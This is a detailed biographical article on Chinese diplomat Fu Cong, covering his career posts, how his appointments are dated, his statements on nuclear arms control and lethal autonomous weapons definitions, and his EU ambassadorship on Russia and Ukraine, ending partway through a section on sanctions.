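# Fu Cong: Chinese arms control diplomat, ambassador to the EU and Permanent Representative to the United Nations

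## Education, career and offices held

Fu Cong (傅聪, born June 1965) is a Chinese diplomat who has been China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations since April 2024. As ambassador, he speaks and votes for China at UN headquarters in New York, including on the Security Council, where China is one of five permanent members with a veto. Fu joined the Foreign Ministry in 1987 and has worked mainly on arms control and in international organisations. He was previously disarmament ambassador in Geneva, head of the ministry's arms control department and ambassador to the European Union. He still held the New York post on 24 November 2026, when he told a Security Council debate that artificial intelligence and unmanned systems could become tools for peace or drivers of escalation, according to People's Daily's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

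Fu started his diplomatic career in 1987 "after graduating from university", according to the United Nations' biographical note for his arrival in New York, *New Permanent Representative of China Presents Credentials*. That phrase is the only official description of his education. Neither the note nor the Foreign Ministry's notices of his appointments include his university, subject or degree.

| Dates | Post |
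|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | Staff member, then attaché, Department of International Organizations and Conferences, Foreign Ministry, Beijing |
| 1991–1992 | Attaché, Chinese mission to the UN Office at Geneva |
| 1992–1996 | Attaché, third secretary, then deputy director, Department of International Organizations and Conferences |
| 1996–1997 | Second secretary, Chinese mission to the UN in Vienna |
| 1997–2004 | Second secretary, division director, counsellor, then deputy director-general, Department of Arms Control, Beijing |
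| 2004–2005 | Deputy director-general, Foreign Affairs (Overseas Chinese Affairs) Office, Xinjiang regional government |
| 2005–2007 | Counsellor, then minister-counsellor, Chinese mission in Geneva |
| 2007–2013 | Adviser to the Director-General of the World Health Organization |
| 2013–2014 | Cyber affairs coordinator, Foreign Ministry |
| 2014 or 2015 to 2018 (title until February 2019) | Deputy permanent representative in Geneva and ambassador for disarmament affairs |
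| 2018–2022 | Director-general, Department of Arms Control |
| December 2022–March 2024 | Ambassador and head of mission to the European Union |
| Since April 2024 | Permanent Representative to the United Nations, New York |

### The posts before 2015

Fu's first office handled multilateral diplomacy, which states conduct together in bodies like the UN. It covers political, human rights, social and refugee questions and guides Chinese missions abroad on them, according to *The Department of International Organizations and Conferences*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That description is recent, and the ministry must have divided its work somewhat differently in 1987, because it had no separate arms control department for another ten years.

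In 1991 he went to Geneva as an attaché, a junior diplomatic rank, at China's mission to the UN office there and to other international organisations in Switzerland. He returned to his old department a year later.

Geneva is also the seat of the Conference on Disarmament, where Fu later represented China. Its 65 members include the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Diplomats often call it the only multilateral forum for negotiating disarmament treaties. Its subjects include nuclear disarmament, a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, preventing an arms race in outer space, and assurances that nuclear weapons will not be used against states without them. Unlike the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, the Conference works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision, and its members disagree about which subject should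 come first. It has held no substantive negotiations since it produced the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, according to *軍縮機関* ("disarmament machinery") by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Ambassadors to the Conference since then have stated positions and argued over the agenda, but have had no treaty text to negotiate.

Fu's next foreign post was in Vienna, home to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes. He stayed about a year. In 1997 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs created its Department of Arms Control, which Fu would later run, and he worked there almost from the start, joining as a second secretary. The department covers arms control, disarmament, non-proliferation and export controls. According to the ministry's list of its functions, it organises policy development and treaty negotiations, works with other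 parts of government on particular cases and guides missions abroad. In seven years Fu rose through four ranks to deputy director-general.

He then spent about a year in Xinjiang, in China's far northwest, as deputy head of the regional government's foreign affairs office. Such offices belong to local government, but the Foreign Ministry guides their work. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Foreign Affairs Office of the People's Government of Beijing Municipality* lists the duties of the capital's equivalent office, which include responding to emergencies that involve foreigners, helping the ministry protect local residents abroad, dealing with foreign consulates and organising international conferences. The comparison is rough because a capital has more of this work than Xinjiang does. The Xinjiang office's title also includes "Overseas Chinese Affairs", which means relations with Chinese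 communities abroad.

From 2005 to 2007 Fu was again in Geneva, first as counsellor and then as minister-counsellor, a senior rank below ambassador. He left the mission for the World Health Organization, the UN's public health agency, also based in Geneva, where he worked for its head for six years. The UN calls him an adviser to the Director-General, while the South China Morning Post's *China nominates new EU envoy, moving to fill 10-month vacancy* calls him special assistant to Margaret Chan, who led the organisation at the time.

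In 2013 he returned to the ministry as coordinator for cyber affairs. The UN gives only the title, but later practice suggests what the job involved. In 2024, *The Department of Arms Control*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, included among the department's news an interview with a later cyber coordinator, Wang Lei, and a round of cyber talks with France. The ministry evidently came to treat conflict in cyberspace as part of arms control. By 2026, according to a list of the ministry's statements, it had widened Wang's title to cyber and digital affairs, and the head of the arms control department, Sun Xiaobo, was also coordinator for AI affairs.

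### How China appoints an ambassador

Sources give different dates for the start and end of several of Fu's posts, mostly because an ambassador's appointment takes months and they date it by different steps in the process.

China chooses candidates for diplomatic posts out of public view. The Foreign Ministry oversees the personnel work of missions abroad, according to its *Main Responsibilities of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*. China adopted its first law on diplomats abroad in 2009, according to China Daily's *China adopts law on diplomatic personnel* (2009). The press sometimes learns of a choice early, as when the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported Fu's nomination to Brussels well before he left Beijing.

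Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, formally decides whom to appoint or remove as ambassadors, and the president carries out its decisions. The public then learns of the changes in batches, through short notices that give each new ambassador's name, the post and the person replaced.

The last step is accreditation, in which the receiving side accepts the envoy's papers. An ambassador to another country needs that country's consent beforehand. An envoy to the UN presents credentials, a letter certifying that he may act for his government, to the Secretary-General in New York or to the head of the UN office in Geneva. *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the most recent Geneva handover by a Chinese envoy. The Security Council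 also has the Secretary-General examine and report on the credentials of each member's representative.

The UN dates Fu's disarmament post in Geneva from 2014 to 2018, but Beijing Review's *China Calls for Safeguarding Post-War International Arms Control Regime* (2015) described him as "newly appointed" when he addressed the Conference on 9 March 2015. The two dates are consistent if he received the post late in 2014 and first appeared publicly in it the following spring, though an appointment early in 2015 would fit the report just as well.

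It is less clear when Fu's Geneva posting ended. The UN gives 2018, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) did not announce until February 2019 that Li Song had replaced him as deputy permanent representative in Geneva and ambassador for disarmament affairs. China Daily's *Chinese president appoints new ambassadors* (2019) dates the legislature's statement to 3 February. By then Fu had been running the Department of Arms Control for at least two months, as a Chinese government website had published an interview with him as its director-general on 24 November 2018. The February notice mentioned Fu only as the man Li replaced. He seems to have done the Beijing job from 2018 while keeping the Geneva title on paper until Li took over, so 2018 is the better end date for his actual work in Geneva and February 2019 for his legal title.

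On 18 March 2024, Table.Media's *Chinese EU ambassador Fu Cong leaves Brussels* (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that Fu would move to the UN in New York. He hosted a farewell reception in Brussels on 27 March, according to *Ambassador Fu Cong, Head of Chinese Mission to the EU* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On 12 April the head of China's foreign aid agency met him in his new capacity. The agency's notice, published the next day, called him "newly-appointed" (CIDCA, 2024), and CGTN's *Fu Cong appointed China's permanent representative to the UN* (2024) was based on that meeting. This is probably why some lists say he took office on 13 April, although he did not present his credentials until 16 April, as Zhang reported in *New envoy reaffirms Beijing's support to UN* (2024).

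The formal notice followed four weeks later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Appoints New Ambassadors* (2024) is dated 14 May and covers eight envoys, including Fu. According to the notice, Xi had "recently" announced the appointments, so 14 May is the publication date and gives little indication of when the decision was made. Fu had already been acting as ambassador for a month by then, so his term did not begin on that date.

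*Pouvoirs du représentant de la Chine au Conseil de sécurité* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's report on Fu's Security Council credentials, suggests an earlier date for his appointment. It records the credentials, signed by China's foreign minister, as arriving on 27 February 2024, when Fu was still ambassador in Brussels. If that is right, Beijing had settled the appointment weeks before the press heard of it. But the February date could be a mistake, because the production codes on the French text appear to read 4 and 7 June, a long delay for a one-page report. The report is therefore only weak evidence of when Beijing decided. It does not show that Fu had started work by February, and mid-April remains the most reliable date for his start.

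### Speaking under instruction

A diplomat speaks under instruction when he publicly states a position his government has given him, whether or not he agrees with it. Fu was speaking under instruction in nearly everything he has said on the record since 2015, so how a Chinese statement is produced affects how much of it can be credited to him.

The ministry's published duties outline how China responds to a proposal in Geneva. The mission there reports the proposal to Beijing, where the Department of Arms Control works out a response with the other departments concerned. Larger questions of strategy go to the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, which the ministry advises. Beijing then sends guidance to the mission, and the ambassador speaks. The published documents contain no drafts or sign-offs, so outsiders generally can't tell which sentences of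 a speech came from Beijing and which the mission wrote.

Fu received the department's guidance while he was in Geneva, and from 2018 he was in charge of preparing it, including for Li Song, his successor there. The later role presumably gave him more say over Chinese arms control policy than any ambassador has, though he still answered to the ministry's leaders and, through them, to the Party.

An envoy's freedom depends on the occasion. He normally has very little on a vote, but in a prepared speech he may choose the examples and the emphasis. An interview leaves more room because nobody in Beijing can script every answer, and a signed article lets him write in the first person. Soon after reaching Brussels, Fu (2022), in *Building confidence for cooperation*, described stepping off the plane on a December morning and recalled earlier visits for talks on arms control and the Iran nuclear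 deal. The memories are his own, but any new ambassador would express the hope for dialogue and compromise that follows, and the friendly tone does not prove that he privately favoured a softer line on Europe. He was more direct about his role in April 2024, when he told Secretary-General António Guterres that he would take Xi's initiatives on development, security and civilization "as a guide", as Zhang reported.

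It is harder to tell how much of the March 2015 speech reflected Fu's own ideas. He cited Xi's "new security concept", which holds that no country should build its security on the insecurity of others, and that part is plainly government doctrine. He also suggested reviving the Conference on Disarmament by admitting more members, adding information security and an arms race in cyberspace to its agenda, and negotiating codes of conduct on pressing threats. Fu had been the ministry's cyber coordinator until the year before, so he may have had a hand in the cyber proposal. But the ministry had only recently created that post and had its own reasons to want the subject on the agenda, and the speech doesn't show whose idea it was.

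Better evidence of Fu's personal views would have to distinguish them from his official positions. A remark that departed from the ministry's line would be some evidence, and stronger evidence if the ministry then corrected it. An argument that Fu made before it became policy, or kept making after policy changed, would also count. Minutes of internal meetings, a memoir, or the recollections of negotiators who dealt with him privately would be better still. His years at the World Health Organization are also relevant, because its constitution forbids staff to take instructions from any government. If Fu was on the staff, anything he wrote there on his own behalf would be less bound by Beijing's line than his later speeches.

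An ambassador's forcefulness is a poor guide to whether he is expressing his own views, since his government can order him to be blunt. A departure from the official line is also ambiguous. Governments sometimes let an ambassador try out an idea they can disown if it goes badly, and outsiders may find this hard to distinguish from a slip of the tongue. The ministry's response over the following days may help to tell them apart, but the ministry could stay silent in either case.

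## Arms control: nuclear and autonomous weapons, 2015–2022

### Who must disarm first

On 8 July 2020 Fu told reporters in Beijing why China would not join the nuclear arms talks that the United States and Russia had opened in Vienna about two weeks earlier. The talks concerned New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the two countries to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, roughly those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. The treaty would expire in February 2021 unless both presidents extended it, and Donald Trump's administration wanted a wider agreement that included China. Trump's envoy, Marshall Billingslea, had said that Beijing had an "obligation" to negotiate, according to CNN's *China says it won't join nuclear talks*. Just before the Vienna session he tweeted a picture of empty seats with Chinese flags and called China "a no-show", according to the Arms Control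 Association's *No Progress Toward Extending New START*.

Zhou (2020), in *Demand for trilateral nuclear talks 'unrealistic'*, gives the fullest account of Fu's argument. Citing foreign think tanks, Fu said that the United States had about 5,800 warheads, 20 times China's total, which made it "unrealistic" to expect China to join trilateral talks. He argued that the countries with the most weapons should cut first, and that Washington should accept Russia's call to extend New START and keep reducing its arsenal, which would create the conditions for others to join. He called the invitation to China a "ploy" that would let Washington blame China, walk away from the treaty and have "a free hand" in seeking military superiority. He denied that China was avoiding disarmament, saying it was ready to discuss strategic stability and nuclear risks among the five permanent members of the Security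 Council, the P5. If the United States came down to China's level, he said, China "would be happy to participate the next day", but everyone knew this would not happen.

The charge of bad faith adds little to Fu's case, since he would have refused a sincere invitation on the other grounds. His case rests mainly on the size of the gap. That is a good reason for China to refuse equal cuts, but a weaker one for refusing to talk at all, because the parties could have discussed a freeze, or a ceiling well above what China had.

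Little of this was new. Fu (2017), in *Statement by H.E. Mr. Fu Cong, Head of Chinese Delegation*, had told a meeting on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that the countries with the largest arsenals had "special and primary responsibilities". China's 2010 defence white paper used almost the same words, according to the Arms Control Association's *China’s Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*. People remembered July 2020 for the offer to join "the next day".

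The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet* put the American total at about 6,000 warheads, including retired ones, and the Chinese total at roughly 300. To meet Fu's request, Washington would have had to give up some 5,700 warheads, or 95%. The percentage would have been higher if only deployed warheads were counted, as under New START. Analysts believed that China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so the Arms Control Association calculated in 2019 that the treaty's rules would count no warheads for the missiles and one for each of China's 20 nuclear-capable bombers. The United States then had 1,365 deployed warheads, and a reduction to 20 would have been a cut of more than 98%. The journal Russia in Global Affairs gave lower figures of 65–75% of deployed warheads, or at least 90% of the total.

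Fu did not say which count he had in mind, and China does not publish its own. Czech Leaders' *Triangularity of Nuclear Arms Control* criticizes China for advising others to come down to its level without saying what that level is. Even a willing American government could not have met the condition without first learning that number.

The State Department responded only to the part of the offer it liked. On 9 July its spokeswoman, Morgan Ortagus, welcomed "China's commitment to engage in arms control negotiations" and suggested that China meet the United States and Russia separately as well as together. China's embassy in Washington replied that Beijing had "no interest" in such negotiations, CNN (2020) reported. A day later Zhao Lijian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, compared the Americans to "a bright person who plays dumb". At the end of the month Trump conceded much of Fu's main point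 when he called China "a much lesser nuclear power" than Russia and said its turn would come later.

Two specialists had argued in 2019 that China should engage. Li Bin, of Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment, told the Arms Control Association that China should consider joining a treaty that counted whole arsenals instead of deployed warheads, because such a treaty would show the commitment to disarmament that China wanted from the United States and Russia. In *China’s Counterproductive Response on New START*, Kulacki (2019), then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argued that Xi Jinping could not lose by saying yes. Xi, he suggested, could welcome the chance for the United States to come down to a level where China could join as an equal. Kulacki reasoned that Trump would take the blame if he refused, and that if he agreed, the American arsenal would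 shrink by an order of magnitude, reducing the danger of a first strike on China.

Fu's offer was close to the answer Kulacki had wanted, but Fu called it hopeless as he made it, and the Chinese embassy put an end to it after Washington replied. The episode supports Kulacki's view on tactics, because Ortagus ended up sounding willing to talk while the embassy refused.

Three months later, Fu gave a Russian newspaper a better reason for staying out. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020), he said that China needed a "certain degree of ambiguity" about its numbers because it had few weapons, would not use them first, and faced a rival with about 6,000 warheads, missile defences and plans to put intermediate-range missiles near China. An attacker who does not know how many missiles a country has cannot be sure of destroying them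 all. This explains why even a freeze or a high ceiling had no appeal. China could have kept all its warheads under either, but someone would have had to count them.

He also spoke more loosely than in a prepared statement. He said American cuts to China's level might not come "in my lifetime" and that Billingslea "doesn't inspire too much confidence in me". In his November *Statement by Director-General FU Cong at the EU Non-proliferation and Disarmament Conference*, Fu (2020) told the American official Christopher Ford that he had exchanged letters with Billingslea and had a "not very pleasant" phone call with him. By his account, bilateral talks had stalled because Billingslea insisted on meeting in person, while Fu, citing the pandemic, proposed a video link. These remarks are probably his own, but they concern Billingslea and how to hold the talks, and they did not change the policy.

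Moscow and Washington extended New START by five years in 2021, after Joe Biden replaced Trump, and it expired in February 2026. Trump, back in office, did not try to negotiate a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He also turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits in the meantime, and his secretary of state called for a "new era" of arms control that included China. The United States and China had held one round of nuclear talks in November 2023, their first in five years, but China suspended the talks in July 2024, according to VOA, the US government broadcaster.

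On 19 November 2026 Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no commitment to cut or cap anything. In *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026), William Yang of the International Crisis Group said that China had avoided a three-way negotiation it considers unfair. Lenta.ru (2026) reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said a day after the summit that there were no grounds to speak of a resumed arms control dialogue. China has become somewhat more flexible about the format since 2020, when Fu would discuss nuclear risks only among five countries or bilaterally, but it has not changed its position on reductions.

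### No first use and minimum deterrence

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and says that it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires. These policies fit together because a country that will only retaliate can have a smaller arsenal than its enemy, as long as enough weapons would survive an attack for some to get through the enemy's defenses.

The number of warheads China needs for a "minimum" deterrent depends largely on its enemy's missiles and defences. If China wants *R* warheads to reach their targets after it has absorbed a first strike, and a share *s* of its force survives and a share *p* of the survivors gets past missile defences, it needs *R*/(*s* × *p*) warheads. To land 30 warheads when half survive and half of those get through, it needs 120. If better American missiles and defences cut each share to a quarter, it needs 480.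 These figures are invented, but they show how the "minimum" can quadruple with no change in doctrine.

Fu argued otherwise in November 2020, telling the European conference that China would maintain minimum deterrence and no first use, and so "by definition" it "will not expand its nuclear arsenal to a large extent". This does not follow, because the minimum needed for deterrence can rise, and in the same session he complained of missile defences and planned missile deployments that would raise it. The month before, he had told *Kommersant* just as firmly that minimum deterrence "will not change" and that a Chinese article calling for 1,000 warheads was "an opinion of a journalist".

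He returned to the subject on 4 January 2022, the day after the leaders of China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2022) records his briefing. Fu called it the first time that the five leaders had spoken with one voice on nuclear weapons, and picked out four points:

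- a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought";
- the five do not target their weapons at one another or at any other state;
- they will preserve and comply with arms control agreements;
- they want to avoid military confrontation and arms races.

Fu said China had pressed for the first two points. There is some support for this on the first point, since Fu (2019), in *Statement by Ambassador FU Cong, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*, had urged all nuclear-weapon states at the UN to reaffirm nearly the same sentence. But the sentence goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and Biden and Putin had repeated it in June 2021, so China was pressing for something the United States and Russia already at least partly accepted. Fu's four points do not include a pledge of no first use, which he had asked of the other nuclear powers in both 2017 and 2019.

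Fu also said the five should next discuss reducing the role of nuclear weapons in national security policy, along with missile defence, outer space, cyberspace and artificial intelligence. His 2020 list of subjects for the P5 included missile defence and space, so cyberspace and AI look like additions. In its account, the ministry did not specify which AI issues he wanted them to discuss. One obvious candidate is whether a machine could ever order a nuclear launch. In 2024 Biden and Xi reached a non-binding understanding that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) cites as an example of risk reduction short of a treaty.

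Reporters at the briefing asked about China's own arsenal. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had forecast that China could have as many as 700 warheads by 2027 and possibly 1,000 by 2030 (DW, *China*, 2022). Fu said that the American claims of a dramatic expansion were untrue. He said China was modernising its weapons for "reliability and safety reasons" (Zhao, *Ministry dismisses claims of nuclear capabilities*, 2022). But he added that China had to reassess whether its forces were sufficient and make sure that they could do their job, because American actions had changed the security environment. This qualification mattered more than the denial, since making a force sufficient may require additional warheads, not just replacements for old ones.

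China built more warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes yearly estimates of every country's nuclear arsenal, put China at about 320 warheads in 2020 and at least 600 in 2025. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) gives SIPRI's 2026 figure as 620 and adds that China may also be deploying more of its warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600, with more in production. These are outside estimates of a secret programme, so the small difference between them means little.

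By SIPRI's figures, China added an average of about 50 warheads a year between 2020 and 2026. At that rate it would reach 700 in the second half of 2027, almost exactly when the Pentagon said it might. The longer-range forecast of 1,000 by the end of 2030 would require faster production, at more than 75 a year. Fu's assurance of November 2020 has not held, because an arsenal that nearly doubles in six years has expanded "to a large extent" on any ordinary reading. American officials had exaggerated too. In 2020 Fu's interviewer put to him a claim by Billingslea that China might already have 1,000 warheads, a number it has still not reached.

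Fu may have believed what he said. The armed forces build and deploy the weapons, and a Foreign Ministry official might not have known their plans. On a more charitable reading of the policy, China still aims for minimum deterrence but now thinks this requires more weapons, which fits what he said about sufficiency. But if the government alone decides what the minimum is and keeps the total secret, outsiders cannot tell minimum deterrence from an ordinary build-up.

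The growth also weakens the argument he made in July 2020. Sputnik (2026), citing SIPRI's yearbook, reported that even with more than 1,000 warheads China would have only about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile. That puts each stockpile at around 4,000 warheads, excluding retired ones, so the United States or Russia would now have to cut about 85% to match China's 620, or 75% if China had 1,000. The gap remains wide, but China's buildup has narrowed it more than American cuts have.

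### Defining lethal autonomous weapons

Fu was disarmament ambassador in Geneva when China worked out its position on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human intervention. States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and landmines. Fu was responsible for the mission's statements, but it is hard to show that he delivered any of them. In June 2016 China told the Conference on Disarmament that "killer robots" had entered several countries' military strategies and that prevention was better than remedy. UN Geneva's *CONFERENCE ON DISARMAMENT DISCUSSES THREE ITEMS ON ITS AGENDA* attributes this to "China" without naming a speaker. Kania's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) likewise attributes China's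 later actions in the CCW to its delegation.

The delegation's position shifted between its first two papers. In December 2016 it supported a legally binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, modelled on the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, "to fill the legal gap". Its April 2018 paper dropped that proposal and asked only for full consideration of how existing law applied. It also warned against prejudging the outcome in ways that might impede the development of AI. But on 13 April, a few days after the paper appeared, the delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban should cover only their use, which would leave states free to develop, build and stockpile the weapons. Kania points out that on the same day the Chinese air force announced details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

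What such a ban would cover depends on the definition in the 2018 paper, which gave a lethal autonomous weapon five features:

- **Lethality.**
- **Full autonomy:** no human intervention or control during the entire task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Self-evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

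Under the Chinese definition, a drone that picks out and attacks soldiers using its own sensors, without human approval, is not a killer robot if an operator can call it off by radio. Most people would call it one. The drone is lethal, and it is autonomous throughout if the operator never intervenes, but it falls outside the definition because somebody could have stopped it. It would fall outside on two further grounds if it could tell soldiers from civilians and its software stayed fixed during the mission. The paper's wording does not settle whether the drone would meet the definition if the enemy jammed the radio and the operator could not stop it for the rest of the flight.

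Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, wrote at the time that a ban on weapons with all five features could be symbolic while "implicitly legitimizing" the semi-autonomous and even fully autonomous systems that lack one of them. She noted that the Chinese military's own dictionary defined an AI weapon far more broadly, as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. She suspected that Beijing wanted to pressure Western armed forces, whose publics care more about the question, while keeping its own options open.

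There are still reasonable arguments for a narrow definition of autonomous weapons. The CCW works by consensus, and the United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain had all rejected a ban by 2018, so a broad prohibition had no chance there. A loose definition might also cover defensive guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. The blinding-laser protocol, China's model in 2016, shows that a narrow ban can work. It prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness but allows those that armies use to measure distance or guide bombs.

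But some armed forces wanted blinding lasers. It is hard to imagine any wanting a weapon that its owner cannot stop and that kills regardless of target, least of all the Chinese military, which by Kania's account prizes central control. The law of war also already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The negotiators could have kept the definition narrow and still covered the drone with the off switch by requiring only lethality and the absence of human control over the choice of target, with an exception for defence against missiles.

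Fu's own recorded remarks on autonomous weapons are brief. At the UN in October 2019, he devoted one sentence to them, supporting "continued and in-depth discussions" in the CCW. In November 2020 he went further, calling for negotiations on AI, cyberspace, outer space and biotechnology that would lead to binding agreements or codes of conduct. He did not mention the five features on either occasion.

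In December 2021 Li Song, Fu's successor in Geneva, presented a Chinese paper on military AI to the CCW's review conference. The paper urged states to keep weapons under human control and not to use AI to pursue absolute military advantage. As head of the arms control department, Fu presumably contributed to it.

In a 2022 CCW paper, China returned to the definition and divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons have the five features from 2018. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the laws of war. The drone with the off switch, which the earlier paper had merely left out, could now qualify as acceptable. The 2022 paper thus made explicit what Kania had called implicit. China abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution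 on autonomous weapons in December 2023.

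## Ambassador to the European Union, 2022–2024

When Fu took over China's mission in Brussels in December 2022, it had been without an ambassador for about a year. Relations with the EU were poor. China would not condemn Russia's February invasion of Ukraine. In 2021 the EU had imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and Beijing had retaliated against European lawmakers, academics and diplomats. The dispute froze the Comprehensive Agreement on Investment (CAI), which would have given European investors more access to the Chinese market. The research institute MERICS, in *EU-China relations under Swedish presidency + China's new EU ambassador* (2023), described a "flurry of meetings" in Fu's first month, meant to show that China was ready to talk.

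China's ambassador to the EU deals with the bloc's institutions, while other Chinese ambassadors deal with the governments of its member states. The job involves meeting officials and lawmakers, carrying messages between them and Beijing, and arguing China's case in public. Fu wanted something from the European Commission, the member states and the European Parliament, and none of them could bargain on behalf of the others. The Commission, the EU's executive, runs trade inquiries. The member states decide on sanctions and must be unanimous. The Parliament has to approve an agreement like the CAI.

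### "No limits" and Ukraine's borders

On 4 February 2022 Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared that friendship between their countries "has no limits" and that no area of cooperation was forbidden (Osborn and Trevelyan, 2022). Russia invaded Ukraine less than three weeks later, and many Europeans took the phrase as a sign that China supported the war.

Fu at first played down the "no limits" description of China's partnership with Russia. In his first long interview, in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese ambassador admits Russian invasion of Ukraine has hurt relations with EU*, he asked Europeans not to "read too much into the terminology" and said that China put no "artificial limits" on its relations with any country. He was much blunter in April 2023 in The New York Times' *China's Ambassador to the E.U. Tries to Distance Beijing From Moscow*, saying that "'No limit' is nothing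 but rhetoric." He added that China was not on Russia's side, had given it no military help and would not arm it, and did not recognise its annexation of Crimea or the Donbas.

Beijing had been backing away from the phrase for a year, so Fu's wording was less of a break with official policy than it sounds. In March 2022 Qin Gang, then ambassador in Washington, had called the UN Charter the "bottom line" of the relationship, according to Liu in *China says UN Charter is the 'bottom line' in relationship with Russia*. Xi and Putin dropped the phrase altogether when they met in March 2023, as China Leadership Monitor noted. Fu dismissed it two weeks later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not correct him at its next briefing, judging by the transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on April 6, 2023* (2023). His message was therefore probably cleared,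 though "nothing but rhetoric" may well have been his own wording.

He used a softer version for Chinese readers. In an interview that the Chinese outlet The Paper published on 24 April, he said that cooperation with both Russia and Europe was "limitless", according to the excerpts in China Daily's *China's cooperation with EU 'limitless' too* (2023). This was not necessarily a retreat from his earlier statement, because it was not publicly known when he had given the interview, as Reuters pointed out in a report carried in Inquirer's *China's cooperation with Europe 'unlimited' as with Russia* (2023). The two statements are also similar in substance, because if China's cooperation is limitless with everyone, the word does not set Russia apart.

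White House spokesman John Kirby called Fu's assurances about weapons "encouraging" but said Washington would judge "actions, not words", according to the Washington Examiner's *US skeptical of Chinese diplomat attempting to distance Beijing from Moscow* (2023). European officials also seem to have been unpersuaded. In May Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, gave foreign ministers a paper that described China's stance as "firmly pro-Russian". In *Ambassador Fu Cong*, an interview for the New Statesman, Maçães (2023) put that charge to Fu, who rejected it. But when Maçães asked whether Russia had started the war, Fu said that was "for the historians to decide". Asked whether Crimea was part of Ukraine, he said China supported the territorial integrity of all countries, "including Ukraine".

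He went further on 16 June. When reporters asked whether China could support Ukraine's aim of recovering its 1991 borders, which include Crimea, he replied, "I don't see why not." He then called these "historical issues" for Russia and Ukraine to negotiate, according to Al Jazeera's *'Don't see why not'*. This qualification weakened his first answer considerably, since negotiations could change the borders. Still, Chinese officials rarely spoke publicly about the annexed territories, and China had abstained when the UN voted on Crimea in 2014.

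Journalists asked the Foreign Ministry twice whether Fu's remark was government policy. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, neither endorsed nor withdrew it, saying she was "not aware of how Ambassador Fu Cong put it exactly" and hoped that the Crimea question could be resolved "through political means" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 28, 2023*, 2023).

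Beijing had treated another ambassador differently two months earlier. Lu Shaye, its envoy in Paris, said on French television that former Soviet republics had no effective status in international law. DW reported that the embassy called this a personal view. Mao told reporters that China respected those countries' sovereignty and that her own words were the official position, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2023* (2023). In *Will China have to muzzle its Wolf Warrior diplomats*, Shi reported that current and former Chinese diplomats called the affair "a diplomatic accident". So Chinese ambassadors sometimes speak out of turn, and the ministry can contradict them within days when it wants to.

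Of Fu's statements in his Brussels years, his answer on the borders is the most likely to have been a personal view. He gave it off the cuff, it went beyond the formula he had used with Maçães three weeks earlier, and the ministry would not repeat it. According to the South China Morning Post's *'China is not Europe'*, his mission had put the Maçães interview on its website, which suggests that the more careful answer was the approved one. But the ministry may also have been content not to retract the looser one, since it pleased Europeans and committed China to nothing. The Asia Society's *Interpreting Xi Jinping's Shifting Strategy on the Russia-Ukraine War* describes Chinese policy at the time as an attempt to placate the West while still supporting Russia, and argues that Xi gave this up from the summer of 2023. In a long speech on rebuilding trust that November, Fu avoided the war entirely.

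### Exports to Russia through China

That spring the EU was preparing its eleventh package of sanctions on Russia. A draft listed eight companies in mainland China and Hong Kong that the EU suspected of buying European electronics and reselling them to Russia. Fu told Maçães that China would retaliate if the EU listed them without solid evidence, but would deal with the problem if it saw proof. An EU official replied that the bloc could not share evidence with a foreign government.

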